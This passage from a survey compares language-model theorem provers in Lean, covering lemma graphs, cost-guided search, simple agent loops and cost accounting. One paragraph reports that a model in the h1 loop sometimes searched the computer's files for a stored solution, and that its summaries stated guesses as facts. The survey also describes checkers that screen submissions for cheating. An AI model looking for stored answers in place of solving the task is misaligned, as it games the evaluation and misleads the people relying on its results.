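6. **Continue downward.** LEAP repeats the process for the new lemmas, depth-first, and backtracks if a branch looks unpromising.

The model may also propose lemmas that the current sketch doesn't need but that might later help in any branch. *Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes a prover that makes its own conjectures and uses a graph instead of its earlier AND/OR tree, also to avoid duplicated lemmas.

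LEAP solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition within two runs. Two other systems, Axiom and Numina-Lean-Agent, had also reported solving all 12. LEAP took 822 minutes in total, against 2,682 for Axiom and 3,889 for Numina-Lean-Agent, though the systems used different models. LEAP has also proved research results, including nine Erdős problems.

### How much the shared lemmas add

The experiments on Lean-IMO-Bench make it possible to follow one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the scaffold around it grows:

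| Method | Basic problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| 128 independent attempts | 6 |
| One attempt with up to 20 revisions | 11 |
| LEAP with a plain tree | 22 |
| LEAP with shared lemmas | 25 |

The plain tree follows LEAP's usual steps, but its branches can't share lemmas. Sharing lemmas raised the score from 73.3% to 83.3%, a gain of three problems. On the advanced set, the score rose from 40.0% to 56.7%, or from 12 problems to 17. The largest gain comes from decomposition together with the planning and checks around it, although these versions of LEAP also do far more work per problem than the simpler methods.

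The graph version solved 42 of the 60 problems, compared with 34 for the tree. Four of the extra eight were advanced problems in algebra and number theory, where long proofs might well reuse lemmas. Two were geometry problems, and the tree had solved none in that area. The evidence is suggestive but not very firm. Provers like this can solve a problem in one run and miss it in the next, and if the two totals came from independent samples, the gap would be only about one and a half standard errors. Using the same problems for both versions makes the comparison somewhat stronger. Kung and colleagues don't report how much computation each version used, so it is unclear whether sharing saved work, allowed more work, or did both.

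Models that are better at organising their own work may need an explicit graph less, and a comparison of LEAP with Numina-Lean-Agent is consistent with this. Numina gives a language model Lean tools and leaves the organisation of the proof to the model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, LEAP solved 25 of the basic problems and Numina solved 13. When both used Claude Opus 4.5, with Gemini as a partner for discussing ideas, LEAP's lead shrank to four problems, 27 to 23. However, LEAP's score of 27 comes from a single brief evaluation, and Numina's usual setup is the one with Opus.

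### A lemma that restates the goal

Lean can confirm that a goal follows from some lemmas, but the lemmas may be no easier to prove than the goal. In the most extreme case, a lemma restates the goal. Kung and colleagues saw this happen when they removed the model review from LEAP and ran it on Problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam, the problem LEAP took longest to solve.

One goal was to show that two sets of permutations have the same size. LEAP rewrote the sizes using their definitions and made the result a lemma. To prove this lemma, it reversed the rewriting and proposed another lemma, identical to the original goal except for its name. Lean accepted both steps. The software treated the repeated statement as a new goal, and LEAP repeated the same useless decomposition until its budget ran out.

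The full system had proved A5 on its second run. Without the review, it failed in all eight runs. These counts are weak evidence, because even if the review made no difference, there would be a one-in-five chance that the only success in ten runs fell in one of the two with review. The record of the failed search is more convincing because it shows exactly what the review was meant to prevent. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) guards against the same risk with a prompt telling its lemma planner that new lemmas "must do real work" and must not just restate the current goal.

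A simple comparison of statements would catch an exact copy, but not a lemma that is slightly different and just as hard. To catch such a lemma, the prover needs to estimate how hard it is.

### Putting a price on each plan

LEAP's review either accepts or rejects a decomposition. LEVER, from October 2026, estimates what each open goal would cost to prove and adds up the estimates. The cost of a decomposition is the sum over its subgoals, and the cost of a goal is the minimum over its decompositions:

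V(decomposition) = V(subgoal 1) + V(subgoal 2) + …

V(goal) = the smallest value of c + V(decomposition)

Here c is the cost of the step from the goal to that decomposition. A proved goal costs nothing more, and a false goal has infinite cost. When LEVER allocates money, it also sets c to zero for steps it has already taken, because that money has been spent.

Programs have used such formulas since the 1970s. The standard algorithm is AO\*, which Gao (2021), in *On AO\*, Proof Number Search and Minimax Search*, traces to work by Chang and Slagle in 1971 and by Nilsson in 1980. AO\* starts at the top and follows the lowest-cost decomposition of each goal until it reaches an open goal, which it expands. It then goes back up, recalculates the costs, marks the new lowest-cost choices, and repeats. If its estimates never exceed the true costs, the first complete solution it settles on has the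 lowest cost. *A Framework for Searching AND/OR Graphs with Cycles* calls such estimates "admissible", the usual term. As in LEAP, the graph must have no loops.

Shared lemmas complicate the sums. *Additive AND/OR Graphs* (Martelli and Montanari, 1973) counts a shared subproblem every time it occurs in a solution, even though the program solves it only once. Counting it once would be more accurate, but finding the solution with the lowest total would then be NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in general. As a compromise, LEVER counts each shared lemma only toward the total of the goal whose decomposition first introduced it.

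AO* also doesn't specify which subgoal of a plan to try first. Gao gives an example in which trying one subgoal first shows immediately that the plan would take too much work, while trying the other first wastes a step. He also estimates how hard each subgoal would be to disprove, so that the search can start with the one most likely to rule out the plan. LEVER largely avoids the choice by working on up to 25 subgoals at once.

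### Plans from a random proposer

AO* assumes that expanding a goal reveals all the ways to decompose it. A language model proposes one decomposition at a time, can keep proposing them practically without limit, and might produce a better one next. A goal can therefore be worth expanding again even if it already has several decompositions, and ten failed plans don't show that it is unprovable. The estimates are also guesses, so they may exceed the true values. *LEVER* includes a Lean proof that its formulas give the exact minimum for the current graph when the estimates are exact, counting a shared lemma once per use, but no such theorem can rule out that the model's next plan will be better.

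To decide when to prompt the model for a new plan, LEVER gives every goal an extra, imaginary plan called a prior. The prior's value is the estimated effort of proving the goal with a new plan. If this is far enough below the estimate for the best existing plan, LEVER prompts the model for another one, which the paper calls a redraw.

For cost and proof length, the first estimate comes from a language model, which reads the goal and chooses one of seven ranges. LEVER then corrects the estimate as results come in:

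log V = (n · log V₀ + log v₁ + … + log vₖ) / (n + k)

The model's prediction is v₀, and the costs of the k decompositions tried so far are v₁ to vₖ. The prediction counts for as much as n results, where n = σ²/ρ². Here σ measures how much the cost varies between repeated decompositions of the same goal, and ρ measures the usual error of the predictions. The prediction therefore counts for less when the usual error is larger.

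Suppose only proof length matters, n = 1, and the model predicts a proof of 400 tokens (the small units of code that LEVER counts). The first proof has 1,600 tokens, so the formula estimates √(400 × 1,600) = 800 tokens for a new attempt. LEVER tries again only if the estimate is shorter than the current proof by a factor of 1.5. Here the factor is 2, so it tries again. If the second proof has 800 tokens, the new estimate is the cube root of 400 × 1,600 × 800, which is again 800. LEVER keeps the second proof because the estimate is no shorter.

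A failed attempt has no final cost to put in the formula, so LEVER raises the goal's estimate by a fixed factor, about 1.85 for dollar costs. One failure can be enough to change the plan. In this example, a theorem has two decompositions, A and B, each with two lemmas:

| After | Cost of finishing A | Cost of finishing B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0.20 + $0.10 = $0.30 | $0.15 + $0.20 = $0.35 | A |
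| A's second lemma proved, its first attempt at the other failed | $0.37 + $0 = $0.37 | $0.15 + $0.20 = $0.35 | B |
| B's first lemma proved, its second reported false | $0.37 + $0 = $0.37 | infinite | A |

After the first failure, LEVER estimates that B will take less work than A, even though it has already proved half of A. When B fails too, LEVER returns to A and still has the lemma it proved there. Inaccurate estimates can lead LEVER to choose the wrong plan. Here, it would have been better to keep working on A's hard lemma from the start, as a depth-first search might have done.

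Those estimates are rough. On test goals, the model chose the right cost range 34% of the time and was within one range 75% of the time. Its predictions were too low by a factor of about 1.5 on average, but producing them accounted for less than 1% of total spending.

In one Putnam problem from 1972, LEVER used its cost estimates to reject a plan before trying any of its lemmas. It had estimated $0.72 for the theorem but $1.54 for the plan's three lemmas. A second plan had two lemmas estimated at $0.91 in total, and LEVER proved both. *LEVER* reports that such cases were rare and that replacing a plan did not always save money. LEVER solved more problems than a single-conversation agent at lower average cost, but the paper attributes the saving mainly to shorter prompts. This suggests that dividing problems into lemmas helped more than choosing between plans. The model divided even simple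 problems too readily, so LEVER forces a direct proof for goals that look cheap or lie five levels down.

### Steering towards shorter or purer proofs

The same calculation works for quantities other than money. A user can assign a penalty to each token of Lean code, or to each use of a theorem from an unrelated part of mathematics, and LEVER then minimises the combined total. Every proof must still pass Lean's checks.

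Mathematicians call a proof pure if it uses only ideas that belong to the subject of the theorem. LEVER approximates this using the organisation of Mathlib. Roughly, a library theorem counts as impure if neither its name nor its folder matches anything in the statement to be proved. For example, one lemma states, in terms of measure theory, that a certain right triangle has area ½. One proof slices the triangle and integrates, and it has 25 impure references. Another uses the fact that the triangle is half of a square, and it has six. The measure is crude because it counts an essential idea from another field and a routine lemma from the same field equally.

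The experiment used 20 Putnam problems that an open-source agent from NearAI had already solved in single long conversations. It compared the agent's original proofs with LEVER's proofs and with the agent's own rewrites of the originals. The costs for the rewrites include finding the original proofs.

| Aim | Method | Average reduction | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer impure references | Rewriting | 33% | $2.88 |
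| Fewer impure references | LEVER | 42% | $1.85 |
| Shorter proof | Rewriting | 31% | $1.83 |
| Shorter proof | LEVER | 21% | $2.59 |

Rewriting was better and cheaper than LEVER for length. For purity, LEVER was cheaper and did better on average, but its nine-point lead is uncertain because rewriting's results varied so much that the standard error of their average is about 23 percentage points. LEVER's results varied much less. On one problem, rewriting raised the number of impure references from 29 to 132. Telling the NearAI agent to look for a pure proof from the start made its proofs 11% less pure.

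The difference is probably because a prover can often shorten a proof with local edits but may need a new argument to make it purer. One 1964 problem, for example, is to find how many regions are formed when n great circles divide a sphere. NearAI's proof used 44 impure theorems, from topology, convexity and the theory of group actions, while LEVER's used eight, mostly from the linear algebra of the planes that contain the circles.

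## The case for a strong model in a simple loop

Moalla and colleagues, who favour simple loops like the NearAI agent's, argue that papers on new workflows often credit the workflow with gains that came from a stronger model, a larger budget or a weak baseline.

Moalla and colleagues' example of a weak baseline is the one Chung and colleagues used for Goedel-Architect, which was DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Lean tools but no blueprint. That baseline solved 54.5% of a 200-problem sample of PutnamBench in 32 attempts, while Goedel-Architect solved 75.6% of the full set, so the blueprint seemed to add about 21 percentage points. But in h1, Moalla and colleagues' own simple loop, the same model solved 89.0% of the full set in one long attempt per problem. The attempt cost more than twice as much as a single run of Goedel-Architect, but it shows that the model could do much more without a blueprint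 than the baseline suggested.

A stronger model can have just as large an effect. FormalQualBench is a set of 23 theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam. The same h1 loop proved 9 of them with Claude Opus 4.7, 13 with Opus 4.8 and 14 with GPT-5.6 Sol. If a paper introduced a new workflow and switched from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 at the same time, readers could easily credit the workflow with the four extra theorems.

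### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay on seventy years of AI research, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that can use more and more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Building in that knowledge helps at first, but progress later levels off. Moalla and colleagues expect the same to happen to provers whose designers prescribe planning, decomposition and teams of specialised agents.

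The essay doesn't clearly favour their side, though, because a supporter of AND/OR graphs could cite it too. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with computation, and his first example is the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search. AO\* likewise uses no knowledge of mathematics and can explore more plans with more computation. Sutton also grants that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", so experiments are needed to show whether a particular workflow is still worth using today.

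### How h1 works

h1 gives a language model a Lean file that contains the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. It then works in rounds:

1. The model edits the file, usually changing one passage at a time. After every edit, Lean compiles the file and returns the errors and the goals that are still open.
2. Between edits, the model can search Mathlib by description, by the form of a statement or by exact text. It can also look up definitions and test fragments of code without changing the file.
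3. The round ends when the model submits the file or reaches a limit on turns, such as 50. A turn is one response from the model together with any tools it calls.
4. A separate program, SafeVerify, checks the submission. It compares the theorem with the original, rejects placeholders and added axioms, and runs the proof through Lean's kernel again. It can also accept a proof that the statement is false.
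5. If SafeVerify rejects the file, a second call to a language model turns the transcript of the round into a short summary. The summary lists the lemmas that compiled, useful names from the library and approaches that failed. Moalla and colleagues call this step reflection.
6. The next round starts a new conversation with the original theorem, the current file, SafeVerify's feedback and the summary.

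The loop stops when SafeVerify accepts a proof or the money runs out. Easy problems need only one round. h1 solved a 1972 Putnam problem for $0.15 using Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. It made 20 edits, ran three tests of code fragments and submitted once.

For complicated proofs, h1's prompt recommends that the model sketch the structure with `sorry`, read the subgoals and prove them one by one, but the code doesn't require it to split a theorem into lemmas. A proved lemma stays in the file, so the model doesn't have to prove it again. h1 therefore offers some of the benefits of a graph scaffold, but the model decides when to divide a proof and what to keep. The only record of alternative plans is what the model leaves in the file or the summary.

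*daVinci-Prover* (2026) describes a similar loop for a model trained to prove theorems. Lean checks each edit automatically, and the model has an optional folder for drafting lemmas. Models don't always use the extra structure they are offered. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), a GPT-5.6 Sol agent derived a set of theorems about neural networks from a single prompt. It could have started other agents to share the work but did everything alone.

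### AxProverBase and its ablations

h1 builds partly on AxProverBase, a deliberately plain prover by Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*. They wanted a plain loop that anyone could rerun with the latest model, so that new designs would have something to beat.

The main difference from h1 is that AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof in every round. The model may call its search tools once before returning a full proof. Lean compiles the proof, and a second model checks it for cheating. If the proof fails, the first model updates a page of notes and tries again, using the notes, its last attempt and the error messages.

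Rewriting is expensive because model providers charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads. To fix one line of a 200-line proof, h1's model can send a small edit, while AxProverBase's model has to write all 200 lines again. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* describes a problem on which AxProverBase spent $5.48 without producing a complete proof that compiled. Of this, $4.33 went on output, mostly on reasoning out the whole proof again each round.

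Requena and colleagues tested the parts of AxProverBase on 100 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems, using Claude Opus 4.5. They started with the bare model and added one part at a time:

- **Feedback from Lean** gave the largest gain. Without it, each of the models they tested solved only about 5% of the problems in 20 independent attempts.
- **Memory** gave the second-largest gain. Notes written by the model worked better than a record of its last five attempts. With notes, it proved 7% more theorems at a 20% lower total cost, and its results varied half as much between runs.
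- **Search tools** gave a smaller gain.

Together, memory and search cut failures from wrong names by 53% and failures from Lean syntax errors by 26%, while failures from goals left open hardly changed. The model therefore spent more of its rounds on the mathematics and fewer on getting Lean to accept its code.

The ranking may not hold for other loops. Requena and colleagues added search last, and the model could use it only once before each proposal. Moalla and colleagues found that search mattered much more when the model could act on the results over many turns. Earlier work had already pointed to the importance of feedback. In *Ax-Prover* (2025), which describes AxProverBase's predecessor, access to Lean tools more than doubled Claude Sonnet's score on every test set.

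With a larger thinking budget for Opus 4.5 and up to 50 rounds, AxProverBase proved 54.7% of PutnamBench and 24% of FATE-X. The average cost over five test sets was about $12.60 per problem. Hilbert scored 55.9% on PutnamBench in a comparable single run. It used up to 1.88 billion tokens per problem, while AxProverBase used at most 4.2 million. But Hilbert relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, so we can't tell how much of the difference in tokens comes from AxProverBase's simpler design.

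Even a comparison of models inside one loop can mislead. In AxProverBase, the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models. But 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed attempts, and 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's, failed because the model tried to import a part of the library that didn't exist. For the two Claude models, the figure was about 1% or less. This mistake can't cause a failure in h1, because its file already imports all of Mathlib. A one-line change to the code could therefore have removed part of the apparent difference in ability.

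### What h1 solved

Moalla and colleagues report these results, each from one run per problem:

| Test set | Model | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | GPT-5.5 | 670 of 672 | $9.17 |
| PutnamBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 598 of 672 | $1.08 (estimated) |
| FATE-X | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 of 100 | $38 |
| FATE-X | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81 of 100 | $113 |
| Formal Conjectures, solved subset | GPT-5.6 Sol | 78 of 100 | Under $9 each for the first 66 |
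| Formal Conjectures, solved subset | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73 of 100 | Up to $25 each for the first 66 |
| 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 6 | $8.33 |

The two pairs of rows for FATE-X and Formal Conjectures show how much a newer model can improve results when the loop stays the same. On FATE-X, GPT-5.6 Sol solved nine more problems than Gemini 3.1 Pro for about a third of the price.

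Moalla and colleagues ran eight more attempts on each of the two PutnamBench problems that GPT-5.5 had missed. Seven attempts succeeded on one problem, whose Lean statement the benchmark's maintainers had corrected in the meantime, and one attempt succeeded on the other. Including these attempts, the average cost across all 672 problems was $17.86 per problem.

One successful run is enough to show that a simple loop can solve a problem, since Lean has checked the proof. Establishing small differences between systems takes repeated runs, because the same system's score can vary. When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with Claude Opus 4.6 on FormalQualBench four times, it solved 7, 6, 8 and 6 of the 23 problems.

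The models' training data may also have included solutions to many of these problems. That would help any prover using the same model, but it might help a simple loop more, because a model that has memorized the argument needs a planner less. The olympiad result is useful here because GPT-5.6 Sol came out before the contest.

The loop could also write long proofs. One run produced a 7,124-line file proving the Borsuk–Ulam theorem. In its two-dimensional form, the theorem is that any continuous map from a sphere to a plane sends some pair of opposite points to the same place. Simple loops have even settled open problems, although *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) reports that its simple loop cost more than a fuller system on the hardest ones.

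### A simple loop still needs designing

Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, is also a simple loop. A model edits files, runs commands and decides what to do next. Moalla and colleagues compared it with h1, using Claude Opus 4.8 in both. They also tested a version of Claude Code with its usual file and command tools replaced by h1's Lean tools, and with h1's prompt:

| Scaffold | FATE-X, of 100 | PutnamBench sample, of 100 |
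|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 63 | 81 |
| Claude Code with h1's prompt and Lean tools | 73 | 95 |
| h1 | 83 | 99 |

On FATE-X, changing only the loop raised the number of problems solved by 20, more than the gap between the two models in the previous table. In all three scaffolds in this table, the mathematical plan came from the model.

Claude Code often stopped too soon. Moalla and colleagues looked at 30 problems that h1 had solved but on which Claude Code, with its usual tools, had ended its run normally without an accepted proof. In 28 cases, it left a file that SafeVerify rejected. With h1's tools, including access to SafeVerify, Claude Code solved 20 of the 30.

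The other difference is that h1 starts a new round after each rejection, whereas Claude Code, even with h1's tools, could give up or repeat itself. On one FATE-X problem, Claude Code submitted the same file 170 times. In h1, the model changed the file after each of 17 failures and then solved the problem. Some of the remaining gap exists because a few Claude Code runs failed through connection errors and repeated timeouts, even after restarts.

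Claude Code can also be the better loop. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics in Lean, compares it with the benchmark's standard loop. On 20 problems that only Claude Code solved, it spent a median of $56, against $120 for the standard loop. In 18 of the 20, both followed the same mathematical plan, but the standard loop stopped with one or two gaps left. Claude Code typically wrote 1,402 lines, compared with 415 for the standard loop. Because this comparison covers only problems that Claude Code alone solved, it doesn't show which loop is better overall. But it fits h1's results, where much depended on whether the agent kept working until the proof was finished.

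h1 keeps going partly because of its prompts, which Moalla and colleagues revised after watching it fail. In some runs, the model used Lean to look through the computer's files for a stored solution, so the prompt now explains that there isn't one. Some summaries turned the model's guesses into facts, or repeated its conclusion that a problem was impossible, and the model then believed them in the next round. The summary must now attribute such claims to the model ("You believed…") and leave out any suggestion that the problem is too hard. The main prompt even mentions George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he had mistaken them for homework. On a set of Erdős problems, one attempt with the detailed prompts did better than six with one-line prompts.

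### How often to start a new conversation

The summaries make a large difference. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, h1 solved 554 PutnamBench problems without reflection and 598 with it. Reflection also cut the average cost of reaching the first 554 from $1.96 to $0.69 per problem.

The timing matters as well. Each time the model takes a turn, it has to read the whole conversation again. Providers typically charge about a tenth of the normal input price for text they have already processed and stored, which is called cached input. Starting a new conversation throws this discount away. Keeping the old one preserves it, but models tend to work less well as their input gets longer, an effect known as context rot. Moalla and colleagues varied the number of turns allowed before each reflection:

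| Turns before reflection | PutnamBench sample, Gemini 3 Flash | FATE-X, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 of 100 | 39 of 100 |
| 10 | 72 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| 200 | 60 of 100 | 52 of 100 |

With one turn, h1 cost roughly twice as much per solved problem as with ten. With 200 turns, 86% of the input came from the cache, but the model solved fewer problems. Limits of 10 and 50 turns gave similar results, so the exact limit doesn't seem to matter much within that range.

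The summarising model doesn't need to read everything that happened in the round. When it read only the final attempt and the previous summary, h1 solved 67 problems in the PutnamBench sample instead of 69, and 64 on FATE-X instead of 63. The summaries cost less to produce, but the proving model needed more calls, and the total cost on the PutnamBench sample was about the same.

Even cached text becomes expensive in a very long conversation. On the verification problem that AxProverBase failed to solve, OpenAI's coding agent Codex found a proof for $8.67, of which $6.67 went on rereading cached text. The orchestrated prover in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* used the same model and much the same lemmas but cost $2.36. This is only one problem, but LEVER's savings also came mainly from shorter prompts. A workflow may therefore be worth using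 because it keeps prompts short, even if the model could have found the plan on its own.

More thinking before each action also saves money. On the PutnamBench sample, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 problems at its low reasoning setting, for an average of $20.63 per problem. At the high setting it solved 99 for an average of $5.34, because it needed far fewer attempts at compiling. Requena and colleagues had found that raising Opus 4.5's thinking budget from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens helped as much as doubling the number of rounds, and cost much less.

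### The interface is human design too

If the bitter lesson is an argument against human design, it seems to apply to h1 too. People chose its search tools, wrote its long prompts and decided when it should stop to summarise.

Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the interface by hand. They reply that human design and computation can work together, as Sutton also says, and that the question is where each helps most. For now, they would put human effort into the interface and use computation for the model's reasoning. They expect that a model could later build its own harness, perhaps a better one than people would design.

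The reply works well for the search tools, which the model can ignore, but less well for the rest of the loop. The model can't refuse a new round after a rejection or work without the summary, and these rules probably explain part of h1's lead over Claude Code with the same tools. h1's results are good evidence that a strong model can choose its own mathematical plan. But h1 manages persistence and memory for the model, so the results don't show that the model could manage them itself.

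Some early work lets programs design the harness. *HarnessFlow* (2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search to improve harnesses for general tasks, not theorem proving. Across six benchmarks, its harnesses cost an average of $0.23 per task, compared with $0.40 to $0.56 for hand-built ones.

*AIProver* (2026) applies the idea to Lean, with a harness that evolves automatically while its model trains. On a test of formalizing research mathematics, Claude Code scored 41.9% alone, 72.5% when it could pass the Lean work to Numina-Lean-Agent, and 79.8% when it could pass it to AIProver. How much the evolved harness contributed is unclear, because AIProver also has a specially trained model. The combined system is also hardly a simple loop, since Claude Code plans and decomposes the work while a specialist system writes the Lean proofs.

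## What comparisons at equal model and cost show

Most published scores are as hard to interpret as AIProver's, because the scaffold, the model and the budget all changed at once. For example, Chung and colleagues put the cost of PutnamBench at $0.44 per problem for Goedel-Architect and about $244 for Hilbert, but the two systems differ in both scaffold and model. Goedel-Architect ran on the cheap DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Hilbert ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

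Hilbert's cost and score also come from different runs. Moalla and colleagues point out that its developers did not track the computation behind the 70% score, which took many attempts per problem. The $244 cost is an estimate based on a smaller run that solved 55.9%. The same comparison gives AxProverBase a total of $8,467, which is 672 problems at $12.60 each. But Requena and colleagues reported $12.60 as an average over five test sets, not as the cost per problem on PutnamBench.

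### What to count

One attempt can include dozens of rounds of repair, so two provers given the same number of attempts may cost very different amounts to run. Counting tokens doesn't make their costs comparable either, because output tokens cost much more than new input tokens, which cost much more than cached input tokens.

Moalla and colleagues reran AxProverBase on the 100 PutnamBench problems that its developers had used for their ablations. With Gemini 3 Flash in both loops, h1 solved 51 problems that AxProverBase did not. These are the averages for those 51:

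| | AxProverBase | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 4.24 million | 23.13 million |
| Share of input read from the cache | 0.04% | 78.8% |
| Output tokens | 5.97 million | 0.63 million |
| Approximate cost | $20 | $5 |

The last row follows from the model's prices, which are $0.50 per million tokens for new input, $0.05 for cached input and $3 for output. h1 used more than twice as many tokens in total but cost about a quarter as much. Chung and colleagues plot solve rates against total tokens without separating the three kinds, which makes an agent with long, well-cached conversations look more expensive than it is.

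Counting failed attempts matters just as much. In a hypothetical example from Moalla and colleagues, a prover has an 80% chance of finding a proof for $1, a 10% chance of finding one for $100, and a 10% chance of spending $100 and failing. The average cost is $12 for successful attempts and $20.80 for all attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 Putnam problems, where h1 with Claude Opus 4.7 needed more than one attempt to solve all 12. The cost per problem was $29.01 counting only successful attempts out of six, and $105.82 for four attempts with failures included.

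A fair comparison also requires systems to use the same standard for accepting a proof. AxProverBase accepted proofs that used `native_decide`, a Lean tactic that relies on the result of compiled code instead of having the kernel check it. h1's checker rejects such proofs, and applying its rule to nine AxProverBase runs removed 35 proofs.

### LEVER against one long conversation

The best evidence that a graph helps at equal cost comes from *LEVER*. It compares LEVER with NearAI's agent, which then led the PutnamBench leaderboard. NearAI's agent keeps the whole proof and every compiler message in one conversation of up to a million tokens. Both systems used the same version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and had a budget of $3 for each of 80 problems. An unsolved problem counted as costing the full $3.

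| Per problem, except solves | NearAI | LEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 64 (80.0%) | 77 (96.3%) |
| Cost | $1.44 | $0.95 |
| Input tokens | 42.0 million | 17.9 million |
| Output tokens | 0.36 million | 0.62 million |

LEVER used far fewer input tokens but more output tokens. At the paper's prices, this saved about 68 cents per problem on input and added about 17 cents on output.

The difference in the number of problems solved is very unlikely to be luck. NearAI failed on 16 problems and LEVER on three. Even if they never failed on the same problem, chance would produce a split this uneven less than one time in 200.

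NearAI's agent failed on 16 problems in the comparison, and on 15 of them it had used up the whole $3. The agent had already solved all 672 PutnamBench problems in an earlier run with far more time, including one problem that took five and a half days. The experiment therefore shows that LEVER is more efficient on these problems, but not that it can prove things a single conversation can't.

The choice of problems probably favours LEVER. *LEVER* ranks the PutnamBench problems by the cost of NearAI's cheapest successful attempt, from most to least expensive, takes numbers 51 to 150, and sets 20 of them aside for calibration. This selection is likely to include problems that are expensive in one long conversation but cheap in pieces, and to leave out problems that NearAI solves quickly and LEVER might divide needlessly. It also somewhat favours NearAI, which had already solved every one of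 these problems, and it skips the 50 that had cost NearAI the most. The result applies to a fairly hard slice of PutnamBench, and LEVER's advantage on the easier problems could be much smaller.

The size of the advantage also depends on the cache. For its main result, *LEVER* assumes that both systems read 90% of their input from the cache. The real shares were 96.2% for NearAI and 91.4% for LEVER, so the assumption raises NearAI's costs more. The paper also reports the results under other assumptions:

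| Share of input from the cache | NearAI solved, of 80 | LEVER solved, of 80 | NearAI cost | LEVER cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for both | 64 | 77 | $1.44 | $0.95 |
| 97% for both | 71 | 77 | $1.00 | $0.71 |
| As it happened | 69 | 77 | $1.07 | $0.90 |

With the actual cache use, LEVER was 16% cheaper instead of 34%, and it solved eight more problems instead of 13.

LEVER also starts each problem with a separate model call that writes a proof in ordinary language, and it gives this plan to every later call. The totals include the plan's cost. But the experiment didn't test NearAI's agent with such a plan, so the plan may account for some of the gain that seems to come from the graph.

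### h1 against Goedel-Architect

Moalla and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result when they compared their simple loop with Goedel-Architect's blueprints. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 672 PutnamBench problems:

| System | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Architect, one run | 508 | $0.44 |
| h1, with a budget that gives the same score | 508 | $0.46 |
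| Goedel-Architect, up to four runs, starting from ordinary-language proofs | 597 | $1.47 |
| h1, one full run | 598 | $1.08 |

A difference of one problem is too small to mean anything, and the costs are only roughly comparable. Moalla and colleagues ran the model on their own servers, which kept no record of cache use. They estimated from repeated text in the prompts that about 92% of the input would have come from a cache, then applied DeepSeek's April 2026 prices. Chung and colleagues report what they spent, but not the prices they paid or how much the cache saved them. The two costs for 508 problems are therefore practically the same. h1 may have been cheaper at the higher score, but the evidence is weak because the gap is only 39 cents and one of the costs is an estimate.

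The models weren't quite the same either. The ordinary-language proofs for Goedel-Architect's larger run came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash or the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If that made a difference, it probably helped Goedel-Architect.

A later version of Goedel-Architect solved 642 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at $5.80 per problem. h1 solved as many with Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, at $6.32 per problem. The graph scaffold was slightly cheaper this time, but it used the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Pro for part of the work.

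These results suggest that a good loop and a good blueprint system cost about the same on Putnam problems. The costs of two simple loops can differ much more. Humanfia, which also runs a coding agent in a loop, solved 670 problems with GPT-5.5 at $44.60 per problem, almost five times what h1 spent to solve as many with the same model. Humanfia starts a fresh session in every round and carries over only the proof file and a reviewer's comments.

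### Comparisons that h1 did not win

Moalla and colleagues also compared h1 with three systems that prescribe more of the work. Numina-Lean-Agent gives Claude Code optional tools for consulting other models. OpenGauss gives Claude Code written instructions to plan, prove, review and plan again. MerLean repeatedly divides a theorem into lemmas. These are the results with the same Claude model on both sides:

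| Test | Model | Other system | h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam 2025, 12 problems | Opus 4.5 | Numina, without its ordinary-language prover: 4 | 7 |
| Putnam 2025, 12 problems | Opus 4.7 | MerLean: 12 | 11 |
| FormalQualBench, 23 theorems, four hours each | Opus 4.6 | OpenGauss: 8 | 7, 6, 8 and 6 in four runs |
| FormalQualBench, four hours each | Opus 4.7 | MerLean: 9 | 8 |
| FormalQualBench, no time limit | Opus 4.7 | MerLean: 10 | 9 |

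Numina's full system solved all 12 Putnam problems with three models: Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. For problem A5, its developers switched to a special workflow with a budget of $1,000, in which a coordinator assigned planning, sketching and proving to other agents. h1 solved all 12 with GPT-5.2 alone, and A5 cost $81.52. The comparison isn't matched, and Numina may not have spent its full budget, but h1's result shows that A5 didn't require such a workflow. h1 was much slower, though, taking a total of 9,636 minutes for the 12 problems against Numina's 3,889.

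OpenGauss solved eight theorems in its one reported run, and h1 averaged 6.75 over four runs. Moalla and colleagues describe h1 as matching OpenGauss, but only h1's best run did. OpenGauss's instructions seem to add either four theorems or one to Claude Code's total, depending on which run is the baseline. Without OpenGauss, Claude Code solved four theorems in a run by Math Inc., the company behind OpenGauss, and seven when Moalla and colleagues reran it with a small model checking whether the work was finished.

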